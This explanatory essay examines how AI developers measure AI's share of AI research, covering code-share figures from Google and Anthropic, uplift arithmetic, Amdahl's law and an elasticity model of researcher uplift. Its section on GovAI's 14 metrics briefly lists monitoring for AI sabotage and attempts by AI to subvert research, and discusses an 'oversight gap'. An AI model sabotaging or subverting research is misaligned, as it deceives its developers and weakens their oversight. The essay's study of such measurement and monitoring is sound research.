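# Measuring how much AI research is done by AI: what developers could report, and how each figure can mislead

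## What "the share of AI research done by AI" can mean

AI research is the work of making AI systems better or safer, by choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, writing code, analysing results and training models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, increasingly give parts of this work to models they have already built. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025. One participant from a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to build around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

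Governments, investors and the public want to know how much AI research is done by AI, and developers have begun to supply figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects several for Anthropic. Its Claude models write more than 90% of its merged code, which is code accepted into the company's main codebase, usually after review. Yet AI leads only 26% of Anthropic's AI research work. Either figure could be reported as "the share of AI research done by AI". Both can be right, because the first measures how much of the code AI writes and the second measures how much of the research work AI leads.

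### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team at a frontier developer suspects that repeated documents in the training data make its models worse at mathematics. The team wants to build a filter that removes near-copies, train some small models with and without it, and compare their scores. These steps are typical of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. The division roughly follows Owen (2024), who interviewed researchers about their work for *Automation of AI R&D*.

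The project starts when somebody thinks of the filter and somebody decides that it deserves machine time ahead of twenty other suggestions. AI can propose ideas and help rank them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

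Then the team designs the experiment. It picks the size of the small models, decides what counts as a near-copy, and writes the code for the filter, the training runs and the tests. AI helps most at this stage. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a terminal or a code editor, can write and debug much of that code. A language model can also read the documents and judge which ones are near-copies, a job that once needed a person.

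Running the experiment may only mean starting the code, but larger runs spread over many machines and fail in odd ways, so someone has to watch them and step in. AI can watch too, though Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well that works. When the runs finish, AI can draw the charts and pick out patterns across them. People then decide whether the gain is real and whether to use the filter in the next large training run.

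Four steps are still a coarse picture. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, whose nearest entry to an AI researcher includes tasks like "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe many kinds of work. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. It wanted such a list partly to avoid "streetlighting", the habit of extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. Code is an obvious example of something easy to measure, but Owen's interviewees in 2024 expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, so a figure for code covers the part of the job that researchers expected AI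 to take over first.

### Why people want a figure

If AI does more of the research, models may improve faster, leaving everyone outside the company less time to notice new capabilities and respond. People disagree about how much faster. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop expected each round of automation to speed up the next, while others expected progress to level off when it reached tasks that AI could not do. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this in advance, since each camp can explain away evidence for the other, but they still want companies to release the data.

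People also want to know whether humans still understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that the research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, because agents leave extensive logs and researchers who no longer write code have more time for checking. But it can also widen the gap, because agents produce much more to check and those researchers may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

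Finally, some company policies depend on how much AI contributes to AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement refers to a model whose effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. None of these thresholds is a percentage, so a company could publish the share of its code written by AI every month without revealing whether it had crossed its own threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July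 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### One project, four numbers

Suppose that in the filter project, AI wrote 8,000 of the 10,000 lines of code (80%). The team split the work into ten tasks, and AI led six of them under human supervision (60%). Five decisions shaped the outcome: which idea to try, how large the test models should be, what counts as a near-copy, whether to believe the result, and whether to use the filter. AI made one of the five (20%), deciding what counts as a near-copy. The project took 10 weeks, and the team thinks it would have taken 16 without AI.

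An AI share is the fraction of some stated quantity credited to AI. Lines, tasks and decisions are all reasonable quantities, and they give 80%, 60% and 20% for the same piece of work, so a share is meaningless unless the quantity is stated. Even then, the share can depend on how the work is divided. If the team had split each of the six AI-led tasks in two, AI would have led 12 of 16 tasks, or 75%, without any change in the work itself.

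The weeks instead measure uplift, which is how many times as much a person or team gets done with AI as they would without it.

| Stage | Weeks without AI (estimate) | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea, designing the test | 2 | 2 |
| Writing code | 7 | 2 |
| Waiting for training runs | 4 | 4 |
| Analysing results and deciding | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

The uplift is 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6. The time saved is 6 weeks out of 16, or 37.5%. The two numbers carry the same information, because work with an uplift of u takes 1/u of the old time:

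time saved = 1 − 1/uplift

Here the share of time saved is 1 − 1/1.6 = 0.375. A company could call this project "60% faster" or say it took "37.5% less time", and a careless reader will take those for two different results. The time saved also levels off quickly as uplift rises. An uplift of 2 saves 50% of the original time, 4 saves 75%, and 10 saves 90%, so doubling the uplift from 10 to 20 saves only another 5%.

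The table also shows why having AI write 80% of the code saved much less than 80% of the time. Coding went 3.5 times faster, but the training runs took just as long. If AI had written every line instantly, the project would still have taken 8 weeks, for an uplift of 2. The steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain, an instance of Amdahl's law from computer science.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the 16 weeks. The team can count lines in a log, but nobody ran the project without AI, so 16 weeks is a guess at how long it would have taken. If the true figure were 12 weeks, the uplift would drop to 1.2 and the time saved to about 17%.

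A third quantity, acceleration, is how many times faster a developer's models improve than in some earlier reference period, whatever the cause. More chips or staff could produce it without any help from AI. The filter team could also finish in 10 weeks without the company's models improving any sooner, for example because the filter was useless or because every team was now waiting for the same machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the further possibility that developers need more automation just to keep up the current pace. In that case, the AI share would rise while acceleration stayed at 1.

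METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much these quantities can differ. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's models, however, have improved since October 2025 at a measured 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the company's, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but that figure is a share of the speed-up rather than of the research.

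### Fourteen metrics

The most systematic attempt to work out what to measure is a March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It proposes 14 metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | A weakness that Chan and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI scores on research tasks; AI alone against humans and human–AI teams; whether oversight catches an AI instructed to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Tests leave out the messiness of real research |
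| Survey-based | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI output, by level of review; attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies may define a defect or an incident differently |
| Organizational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how computing power divides among activities; computing's share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval | Other causes, such as hiring cycles or chip prices, can move the same numbers |

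The list doesn't include the share of code that AI writes, although the paper mentions Google's published figure in its introduction. Several of the metrics concern whether anyone would notice if AI did something wrong, rather than how much AI does.

Chan and colleagues say that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, so the metrics should be read together. A rise in AI's part in high-stakes decisions might be fine on its own but would be alarming alongside a rise in defects that reviewers miss. They also describe how a single headline figure could mislead. Almost all of the work could be automated while one human task, such as setting research direction, still limits the pace of progress, so the metrics would be high but progress would not speed up. Automating that last task might then speed up progress dramatically, even though the metrics would barely change.

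They advise companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, how it affects oversight, and how much automation has actually happened. To measure automation, they suggest starting with headcount, computing power and spending, which companies already record. They say governments should build systems for confidential reporting on sensitive matters, such as AI's part in major decisions and attempts at subversion, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, and can write the surveys and time-tracking software that companies would need.

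### Four tests for any figure

Chan and colleagues assess each metric for its limitations, its feasibility and how sensitive the information is. Figures that companies publish about themselves are better suited to slightly different questions, which we can try out on the filter project alone.

The 80% figure is a good measure of who did the typing but not of who did the research, since it would be the same if the filter had been a terrible idea. The 20% figure is a better measure of who did the research, but it gives equal weight to choosing the model size and deciding whether to do the project at all.

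Measures of AI's share can be distorted without outright faking. AI's share of code rises when an agent writes wordy code or a team asks for more automatically generated test files. AI's share of decisions is easy to understate, because a manager who approves an agent's proposal after ten seconds can be recorded as the person who decided.

Measuring code shares costs almost nothing if a company has telemetry, the records that software tools automatically keep of who or what made each edit. A solid uplift figure would require comparable people doing comparable work without AI, which is expensive, and more so if they don't want to give up the tools.

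Outsiders can't check most of these figures unless the company opens its records, and even then the public may not see all the evidence. METR got unusual access at Anthropic and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers can see the estimate but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

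### Who gains from a high figure, and who from a low one

All of this matters more because the companies have a stake in the answer. A high figure advertises a company's AI tools and helps it sell shares. Toner and colleagues note that developers may share data selectively to support a story that attracts investors, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing its stock-market debut as METR's findings came out.

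By contrast, limits on AI-led research, whether from a government or a company's own policy, give companies a reason to understate automation. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could do this for fear of government intervention. They see a similar, smaller problem among individual researchers, who may not want colleagues to know how much of an important decision came from a model.

A single company can have incentives to report both a high figure and a low one in the same month. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's announcement that it may soon meet its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it probably already has, according to a comment that thezvi relayed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. None of this is evidence that Anthropic has skewed its numbers, and a company set on reporting a low figure would be unlikely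 to announce that a threshold is close.

The filter team's employer could tell customers that AI wrote 80% of the code and tell a regulator that humans made 80% of the key decisions, and both statements would be true. A transparency law that required companies to report "the AI share" without specifying what it is a share of would let the company choose which figure to report.

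## Google and Microsoft: the percentage of new code written by AI

Google and Microsoft have usually measured AI's part in their own work as a share of code. In October 2024, Pichai (2024), Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Six months later, on the *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, he raised the figure to more than 30%. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, put his company's share at 20% to 30% that same month, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

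Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, put the share of new code written by AI at nearly half in the *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and at about 50% in the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, held in February 2026. Pichai (2026) then announced 75% in *Cloud Next ‘26*, up from 50% the previous fall.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | AI's part | Total | Human check mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai | "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" | Code generated by AI | All new code | "reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
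| April 2025 | Pichai, on the Alphabet call | "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", now "well over 30%" | Code involving an accepted suggestion | Code checked in | Someone accepts the suggestion |
| April 2025 | Nadella, paraphrased by TechSpot | 20% to 30% of the code in some projects | Code written by AI | Code in some projects, perhaps including old code | None |
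| October 2025 | Ashkenazi, on the Alphabet call | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" | Code generated by AI | "All code" | None |
| February 2026 | Ashkenazi, on the Alphabet call | "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents" | Code written by agents | Google's code | "reviewed by our own engineers" |
| April 2026 | Pichai | "75% of all new code at Google is now AI-generated" | Code generated by AI | All new code | "approved by engineers" |

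Judging by the wording column, the figures in the series may not all measure the same thing. The April 2025 wording is the loosest. Taken literally, it would count all of a 500-line change if its author had accepted one AI suggestion. Journalists also interpreted Pichai's statement differently. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported that more than 30% of *employees* accepted AI-suggested code, while Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) described the figure both as a share of all code and as nearly one in three code *changes*.

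News coverage also drops small qualifying words. McKenna's (2024) headline, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, omits "new", which would extend the figure to decades of existing software, though his article keeps the word. Nadella said "some projects", but in September 2026 TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft, l'AI scrive già il 30% del codice* applied his figure to all the code produced at Microsoft.

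Paige Bailey of Google gave the strictest description of the 50%, as code checked in each week that passes review and is not later removed because of a fault. Her remark appears in *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), a post by Roo Code, which sells AI coding tools, so it is weaker evidence than a definition from Google would be.

### How to compute the figure

Two Google engineers had already published a definition, months before Pichai's first figure. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, described the code completion in Google's internal editor. The editor suggests the next stretch of code, the engineer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing, and the software logs the characters either way. The share is then

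AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

This formula leaves out pasted characters. In June 2024 the result was 50%, so engineers were accepting as many characters from AI as they typed. The same post gives an acceptance rate of 37%, which is easy to confuse with this figure. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions engineers accepted, divided by the number that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer wasn't typing. A company could have a low acceptance rate and a high AI share if its engineers rejected many short suggestions and accepted a few long ones. Chandra and Tabachnyk called the percentage of new characters a "rough measure of impact".

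Google published a figure of 50% in June 2024 and "more than a quarter" in October. AI's contribution is very unlikely to have halved over one summer, so the definitions must differ. We have to guess how, since Pichai gave no formula.

The most likely difference is in what the total includes. "All new code" seems to include code that engineers paste from elsewhere, files that scripts produce, and work outside the editor. The two may also count code at different stages. The engineers' formula counts a suggestion when someone accepts it, even if they rewrite it a minute later, whereas code that engineers have "reviewed and accepted" is still there at the end of the process. Both differences would lower Pichai's number.

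His later wording about code that "involves" accepted suggestions is hard to reconcile with the June figure. If half of all characters came from AI, it would be odd for only a quarter of changes to contain even one suggestion. I guess he was speaking loosely on a call and Google was counting lines or characters all along.

The formula is harder to apply to agents, because an agent that writes a whole change doesn't offer suggestions for anyone to accept. The company instead has to credit lines or entire changes to AI, using the agent's logs or a label the agent attaches to its work. A company that moves from autocomplete to agents may therefore have to change its method just as the percentage starts to rise.

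Researchers who don't have logs can survey people. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage people who do. They estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Assisted code is a much wider category than generated code, and the 42% is an estimate rather than a count, so comparing it with Google's 50% doesn't show that Google is slightly ahead.

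### One week, three percentages

Suppose an engineer on the team building the near-copy filter merges four changes in a week, and every line of code is 40 characters long.

| Change | Characters typed | AI characters accepted | Lines merged | Merged lines from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for spotting near-copies | 4,000 | 2,000 | 150 | 50 |
| Tests for the rule | 1,040 | 6,960 | 200 | 174 |
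| Data loader, mostly pasted from an old project | 400 | 0 | 385 | 0 |
| Bug fix | 560 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 6,000 | 9,000 | 750 | 225 |

AI wrote 60% of the characters (9,000 of 15,000) under the 2024 formula, and 30% of the merged lines (225 of 750). Three of the four changes, or 75%, used AI. The bug fix counts as much as the tests in that last figure, because she let the editor finish one line of it.

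The data loader accounts for the whole gap between 60% and 30%. She pasted its 375 lines, which the 2024 formula ignores. They contain 15,000 characters, as many as she typed and accepted combined, so including them halves the share. The same effect would cut Google's 50% to 25% only if half of all its new code came from pasting, scripts and other routes outside the formula. That is a lot of code, so some of the gap between Google's and Microsoft's figures probably has other causes.

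### What pushes the figure up

None of the following requires anyone to lie, and only some of it makes the engineer more productive.

- Autocomplete gets credit for finishing a long name that the engineer had already chosen. Editors used rule-based tools for completions before language models arrived, as Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* explains, so swapping the old tool for a model can raise the AI share while engineers work exactly as before.
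- Boilerplate, meaning routine code with little thought in it, is what AI produces most easily. In the example, 174 of the 225 AI lines are tests.
- Long-winded code can move the share by several points. If AI had needed 100 lines for its part of the near-copy rule instead of 50, its share of merged lines would have gone from 30% to 34%, and the code would have been worse.
- Bulk edits can swamp everything else. Google Research describes a system in which engineers supply a list of places in the code and a prompt, and a specially trained Gemini model makes the edits. If our engineer used something similar to update an old function call on 1,000 lines, the share would jump to 70%.
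- Code that nobody keeps still counts if the company measures at the moment of acceptance. An AI script of 3,000 characters that she accepts on Thursday and deletes on Friday takes the share of characters from 60% to 67%. Her merged code is the same.

Managers can also push up the share of code written by AI. TechSpot reports that Meta has set formal AI usage targets for its engineering teams. An engineer who is short of a target can ask an agent to write more tests. Some of those tests may be useful, but the share then no longer measures how much the team needed AI.

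### What pushes it down

Light editing can shift credit for AI-written code to a human. Suppose a company credits each line to whoever last changed it, and our engineer renames a variable that appears on every AI-written test line. AI's share of merged lines falls from 30% to 7%, because 174 lines are now credited to her. Retyping a suggestion by hand, which some people do to make sure they understand it, has the same effect.

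The percentage also depends on which categories of code are left out. A company that excludes tests, reasonably, because they don't ship to customers, would report 9% for her week. Experiment scripts are often left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. If a researcher asks an agent for a script, runs it once, keeps the chart and never merges the code, a count of merged lines misses it.

If a company relies on agents to tag their own changes, AI-written code is counted as human-written when an engineer switches the tag off. Code written with another company's tools could also be missed. Some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report relayed in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Pichai did not specify whether the 75% includes code from other companies' tools.

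The percentage also misses help that never becomes code. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* analyses 1,110 written answers, from the third quarter of 2025, in which Google software engineers described how AI tools had affected their work. Most of the answers concerned generating code, finding information, reviewing code or testing. If an engineer asks a model why her program crashed and then types the two-line fix herself, the AI share of that fix is 0%, though the model may have saved her an afternoon of work.

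### Why company-wide code says little about research

Google's percentage covers all new code at the company, including code for its search engine, browser and phone operating system. Code for training and testing AI models is only part of that, and Google doesn't publish a separate figure for it.

Suppose research code is 5% of Google's new code (a made-up number). The company's headline figure could then be 75% whatever share of the research code AI wrote. AI would need to have written 79% of the other new code if it wrote none of the research code, and 74% if it wrote all of it.

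The examples that executives give alongside the number are mostly product work. Pichai mentioned a complex code migration that agents and engineers finished six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier, and a Mac version of the Gemini app that went from idea to prototype in a few days. In the July *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), he added a Chrome team that expected to compress two years of restructuring into three months. These speedups are impressive if true, but they come from large jobs where the engineers know what the finished code has to do. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called the time claims "pretty impossible to fact-check".

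Much research code is short-lived, and its value has little to do with its length. A researcher might change four lines in a training program, wait a week for the result, and learn something that improves the next model. Another might merge 4,000 lines of plotting tools. In a percentage based on lines of code, the second project counts a thousand times as much as the first.

Pichai gave no percentage when he talked about research itself in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that he described agents helping AI researchers "in some automated way" to build models, and thought Google was "pretty far from the end state" of AI systems that improve themselves. Chan and colleagues use Google's 50% more sensibly than most, as evidence that engineers have widely adopted coding tools, which is about as much as it can support.

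### What the figure is still good for

The code share is cheap to collect, and a company that kept its logs can go back and compute it for earlier months too.

The percentage can also show a trend. If pasted code always halves the result, every figure is too low by the same proportion, and a rise from 20% to 40% still means that AI's share doubled. Chandra and Tabachnyk used one formula to plot their measure over time, and the rising line is better evidence of the trend than their 50% is of the level. Google may use an equally stable formula for its public figures, but outsiders can't tell, because the wording has varied between "generated", "involves" and "written by agents". Publishing the formula once, and recalculating the old figures whenever it changes, would solve most of this problem with very little effort.

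Even a clean trend is ambiguous, though. Suppose that in 2024 people at a company wrote 75 lines of code for every 25 from AI, and that two years later AI's share is 75%. The total might still be 100 lines, with AI writing 50 that people used to write. Or people might still write 75 lines while AI writes 225, tripling the total. Readers can't tell which happened unless the company also publishes the total amount of code.

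The measure also has less room to rise as it approaches 100%. By October 2026 Pichai was calling it "like meaningless", saying that AI now deeply influences every part of the code Google touches. He instead cited figures from the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model, when engineers submitted 30% more code changes and rollbacks fell by a third, as Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reported.

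These figures are better in one respect, because rollbacks are evidence of whether the code worked. But Mint points out that they don't establish how much of the improvement came from AI. The count of changes can still mislead, since an agent that splits one change into three triples the count. Pichai's wording also doesn't make clear whether the number or the rate of rollbacks fell by a third. If the number did, then with 30% more changes the rate fell by almost half, which would be remarkable. Four weeks is also a short time for faults to show up.

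## Anthropic: eight times more code, and what that says about research

In March 2025, before Anthropic had published any figure for AI-written code, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said it might be writing essentially all code in twelve months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He expected programmers to still specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

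Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was wrong by a wide margin. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how accurate the forecast had been. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but its estimates would have to be too low by more than a factor of two for the forecast to have been right.

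If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, his forecast was closer to the truth. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it had come true on many Anthropic teams, though not uniformly. If only some teams had reached 90%, the company's average was lower. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, used this narrower reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and still concluded that the claim wasn't true. It also guessed that if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would become less than twice as productive as before, because much of the extra code is easy to produce and of little value.

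In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Two months later, a year after the forecast, *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, said that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code. But it called the forecast too facile, because AI was writing many apps and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written.

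### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published its own figures in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that came out on 4 June 2026 and was covered in Fortune the next day (Nolan, 2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024.

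The figure in The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, covers different code from the 80%. Anthropic's leaders estimated 90% or more for all the company's code, including scripts and experimental code. The 80% is the measured share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the total includes lines that other software generated automatically. If such lines made up a tenth of merged code, Claude's 80% would be 89% of the rest. Pistillo and colleagues, writing later in the year, gave more than 90% for merged code, so they used either a newer count or a mix of these two figures.

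The report also gives different baselines for the eightfold increase, "2021-2025" in one place and 2024 in another. Using 2024 alone or all of 2021 to 2024 gives the same result, because daily output per engineer stayed flat over those years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, because output had started to climb. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts quarterly output at 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. He also notes that 8 is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. That average doesn't show what the median engineer did.

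Because Anthropic published a total as well as a share, we can work out whether Claude mostly replaced human code or added to it, which isn't possible from Google's percentage alone. If the old daily output per engineer was 1, the new output is 8, and Claude writes at least 6.4 of it. At most 1 of those 6.4 can replace code that people used to write, so at least 5.4 is code that the same engineer would not have merged before.

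Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years for the same work. But Anthropic had put off this cleanup, presumably because other work mattered more, so it was probably worth less than four years of an engineer's normal work. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll, its research staff estimated their own productivity gain at about four times.

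### Amdahl's law

Anthropic also names a bottleneck. As engineers produced more code, people couldn't review it fast enough. The filter project's uplift could not pass 2 however fast AI wrote the code, and Amdahl's law gives the general formula for such a limit. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, p is 0.5. Making coding eight times faster would cut those 20 hours to 2.5, so the week's work would take 22.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.78. If coding took no time, the work would still take 20 hours, a speed-up of 2. Cutting the other 20 hours to 15 would then raise the speed-up to 2.67.

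The law assumes that the researcher does the same work as before, only faster. But someone who does the same work twice as fast merges only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so the mix of their work must have changed.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa built an argument on that change in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note of July 2026. He uses a standard formula from economics to work out how much more valuable a researcher's total output must have become if code output rose eightfold. The symbols are:

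- M is the multiple by which code output rose, here 8.
- g is how many times as much code a researcher produces per hour of coding.
- β is the fraction of working time that went on coding before AI.
- U is researcher uplift.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work, such as planning or analysis. When σ is 0, code and other work go together like left and right shoes, so extra code alone is useless. When σ is large, they are more like butter and margarine.

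The value of a researcher's output, Y, depends on the amount of code, q_n, and the amount of other work, q_o:

Y = [β × q_n^ρ + (1 − β) × q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time in the way that makes Y as large as possible, both before and after AI. The fraction of time they spend coding then changes from β to

βg^(σ−1) ÷ [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]

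and their uplift is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Code output rises because people write more per hour and because they spend more or fewer hours on it. M is therefore g times the new coding fraction, divided by β. The β cancels, and the expression left at the bottom is the same as the one inside the uplift formula, which equals U^(σ−1). So

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Kwa knows M and sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people tell him are reasonable. He doesn't know σ, so he tries several values and solves for g and U for each one.

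With σ = 2, the uplift formula becomes U = 0.5g + 0.5, and the formula for M becomes 8 = g²/U. Combining them gives g² = 4g + 4, so g is about 4.83 and U is about 2.91.

At σ = 1, the exponent 1/(σ − 1) is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 the uplift formula approaches U = g^β. The other formula reduces to M = g, so g is 8 and U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

With σ = 0.5, the formula for M becomes 8 = √(g × U), so g × U = 64. Combining this with the uplift formula gives g = about 23.3 and U = 2.75.

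All three results match Kwa's table, which includes more extreme values too:

| σ | Coding speed per hour (g) | Time spent coding after AI | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time coding, so they can only have merged eight times as much code if coding became far faster, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, people spend much more of their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. Kwa thinks a σ below 0.5 is implausible, since it would mean researchers code more than 23 times faster and spend less than 17% of their time coding. A σ of 0 is impossible in his model, because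 code output could then at most double.

The note's title refers to a coincidence. Near σ = 1, σ stops affecting uplift when M equals e², about 7.39, which is close to Anthropic's 8. The method would work much less well at a higher M. If code output reached 30 times the baseline, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 for σ = 0.5 and 8.5 for σ = 2, so a company couldn't repeat the calculation every quarter and expect a reliable answer.

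The result also depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took up before AI. With σ = 1, uplift is 8^β, which is 2 if that share was a third and about 1.7 if it was a quarter. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty with old calendars or a survey of how people spent their time in 2024.

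### Is a line of code still worth a line of code?

Kwa's formulas treat a line merged in 2026 as equal to a line merged in 2022. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83, but that comparison included only ten developers. Dividing Anthropic's 8 by 1.83 gives about 4.4 times as much real code, which implies an uplift of about 2.1 with σ = 1.

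Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, yet output per person more than tripled by mid-2026, and he doesn't think the newer models are much wordier. But he admits wordiness could get worse if people become too busy to read the code at all.

Concise, correct code can still have little value. People at METR now ask AI for things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching long agent runs or a complete rerun of a project's statistics as a sanity check. Kwa tries to partly account for this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that AI speeds up high-stakes work far less. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, low-stakes coding becomes about 23 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, and uplift falls to 2.49. Across the splits he finds plausible,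 uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66. Adding the 1.83 correction for wordiness lowers that range to 1.84 to 2.08.

The assumption about time is harder to correct for. If researchers use their time as well as possible, a big shift towards coding shows that more code is valuable. But people may be writing more code because it has become fun or because their managers like to see it, in which case the increase is weak evidence that more code is valuable. Anthropic's merged code also includes code for the products it sells, and Kwa notes that research would speed up less if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research.

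METR's staff disagree about how far to trust Kwa's argument. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush says, the real increase is closer to 2.5 than 8. The σ = 1 formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which employees the average covers.

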